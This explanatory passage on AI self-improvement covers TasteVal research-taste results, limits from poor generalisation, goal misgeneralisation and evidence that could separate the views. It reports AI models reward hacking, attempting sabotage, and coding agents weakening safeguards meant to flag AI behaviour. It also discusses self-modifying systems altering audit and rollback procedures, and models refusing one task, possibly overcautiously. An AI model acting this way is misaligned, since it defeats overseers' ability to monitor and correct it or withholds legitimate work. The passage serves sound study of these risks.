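In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to devise their own measure of progress, as researchers often do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had the scoring method, so the comparison understates how the models would do against people who didn't have it either.

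To look for new ideas, an AI model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published methods in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of a method, and "invented" ones contained a structural part that was new to the literature. Composed submissions were the most common among the more efficient runs, so models can combine familiar research methods in ways that nobody had published. No submission from the models or the human experts was classed as invented. The experts' submissions were 20 per cent tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Forty processor hours may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not require it.

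Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a self-improving system, this habit would allow changes that scored well by chance to be included in the next version.

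*rTaste* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents, which were worse at judging their own proposals. The agents proposed five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper and predicted which would reach a set threshold. *rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

### Generalisation failures as a limit on self-improvement

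Some researchers expect such weaknesses to limit AI's progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025) after reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. He saw this as the latest example of a problem he had described in the 1990s, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. He concluded that language models are not a direct route to general intelligence.

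François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reasoning models have progressed but argue that the models' performance still depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge.

If the argument holds for self-improvement, research on a new generation of models keeps raising problems that no training data covered. If models cannot handle these problems, people must, and the speed of the whole process depends increasingly on people. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research work ten times as fast and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. A project then takes 9 + 10 = 19 per cent of its original time, so research is about 5 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be at most 10 times as fast.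 OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

Jaffe and Sherburn quantify a similar limit with an economic model of when progress in AI software would sustain itself. If AI ran all the research, the trend they measured would be enough for self-sustaining progress across most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the trend would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and in none of it once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They also warn that progress on *TasteVal* has come from tuning and adapting known methods, and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

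The main reply is that a system does not have to generalise far if each new problem is kept close to ones it can already solve. Lee and colleagues' small transformers went from 16-digit sums to 100-digit ones by training on their own answers to slightly longer sums each round. AI companies can also have researchers divide an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts, use tests to reject bad code, and turn corrected failures into training data. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which fits this account. So does METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up while AI still cannot do the most important work alone.

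However, models need this help at every step. Research has no scale of difficulty like the number of digits in a sum, and the hidden-score version of *TasteVal* suggests that models get considerably less done without a ready-made check. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that generalisation failures prevent self-improvement, but not against the weaker claim that these failures make self-improvement depend on people and good tests.

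### Abilities that generalise further than goals

Other researchers worry more about what happens when abilities do generalise. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

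The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not favour the intended one. Similarly, a correct rule for parity and one that fails beyond 20 digits give the same answers on short strings. But while a network with the wrong parity rule gives useless answers, the game agent used its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

A correct reward does not prevent generalisation failures. *Goal Misgeneralisation* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following even though it was losing points.

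Nate Soares (2022) extended the worry to much more capable systems in *A Central AI Alignment Problem*. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise to many new fields but the training that had kept its behaviour acceptable does not. He argued that failure corrects poor methods and false beliefs in every field, but does not correct a mistaken goal in the same way. Soares compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people have used their intelligence to invent contraception.

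In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

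Incidents at AI companies are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes reports. These agents were competent enough to get past controls, but the incidents alone do not show whether they had learned the wrong goal, misread their instructions or never been trained on a rule for that situation.

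Self-improvement could make such failures last because, as the experiments on safety after self-modification showed, a changed agent passes its behaviour on. Pu and colleagues add that a system able to revise its own improvement process might also change the auditing and rollback procedures people would use to correct it. They found that research on such systems has examined gains in ability more directly than it has examined whether constraints still hold or whether people can still intervene.

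*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules because faster progress was creating new dangers.

Beren Millidge (2024), however, argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that good behaviour may generalise to new situations more easily than skill. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. This gives reason to expect a model to know what people want in an unfamiliar case, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its training.

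Experiments offer some support for this reply. In the video game, placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked. On *TasteVal*'s unpublished tasks, an AI auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of the four leading models that Jaffe and Sherburn list, including Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of cheating partly to careful prompts and an environment that left few opportunities to cheat, so the result is weaker evidence about agents with more freedom. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the eight tasks, which suggests that trained caution can extend to new cases, perhaps too readily.

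### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both views can be right, about different systems or about different tasks for the same system. To tell which applies, researchers would need to measure ability and restraint together on tasks that training did not cover. Suppose an agent trains on tasks of up to four hours, with a rule against changing its own monitoring. It completes 80 per cent of these tasks and breaks the rule in 1 per cent. It then attempts 40-hour tasks of a new kind. If its success rate falls to 20 per cent and it breaks the rule no more often than before, its failure to generalise mainly limits what it can do. If its success rate stays near 80 per cent but it breaks the rule in 15 per cent of tasks, its ability has generalised further than its restraint.

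Such a test should count violations per opportunity, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule. It should also check whether the violations follow a pattern. An agent that has learned the wrong goal is likely to work towards the same unintended result across many situations, as the game agent did, whereas carelessness would produce more scattered mistakes.

Companies could look for a limit by tracking how often people have to intervene in each kind of task. If successive models need less help with familiar work but just as much with new kinds of problem, poor generalisation is holding them back. If they need less help with both, the limit is weakening.

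The speed of progress does not show which abilities AI systems have, because very different abilities can produce the same speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the speed of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and growth in compute has not changed, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would then require nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough overall estimate is ten times.

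But on the same assumptions, labour four times as productive would be nearly enough if AI also chose experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 does on *TasteVal*, since √(4 × 2.3) is about 3. The first case could come entirely from faster routine work, while the second also requires good judgement about new experiments. Neither case is evidence about whether the models' goals generalise.

A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. In July and August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve security. New restrictions on its Astra model then cut the computing power for that class of model by a further 59 per cent in a week. Someone who saw only the drop might have blamed the models' limits. Benchmark scores can also level off because the tests have become too easy, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting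 harder to measure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.
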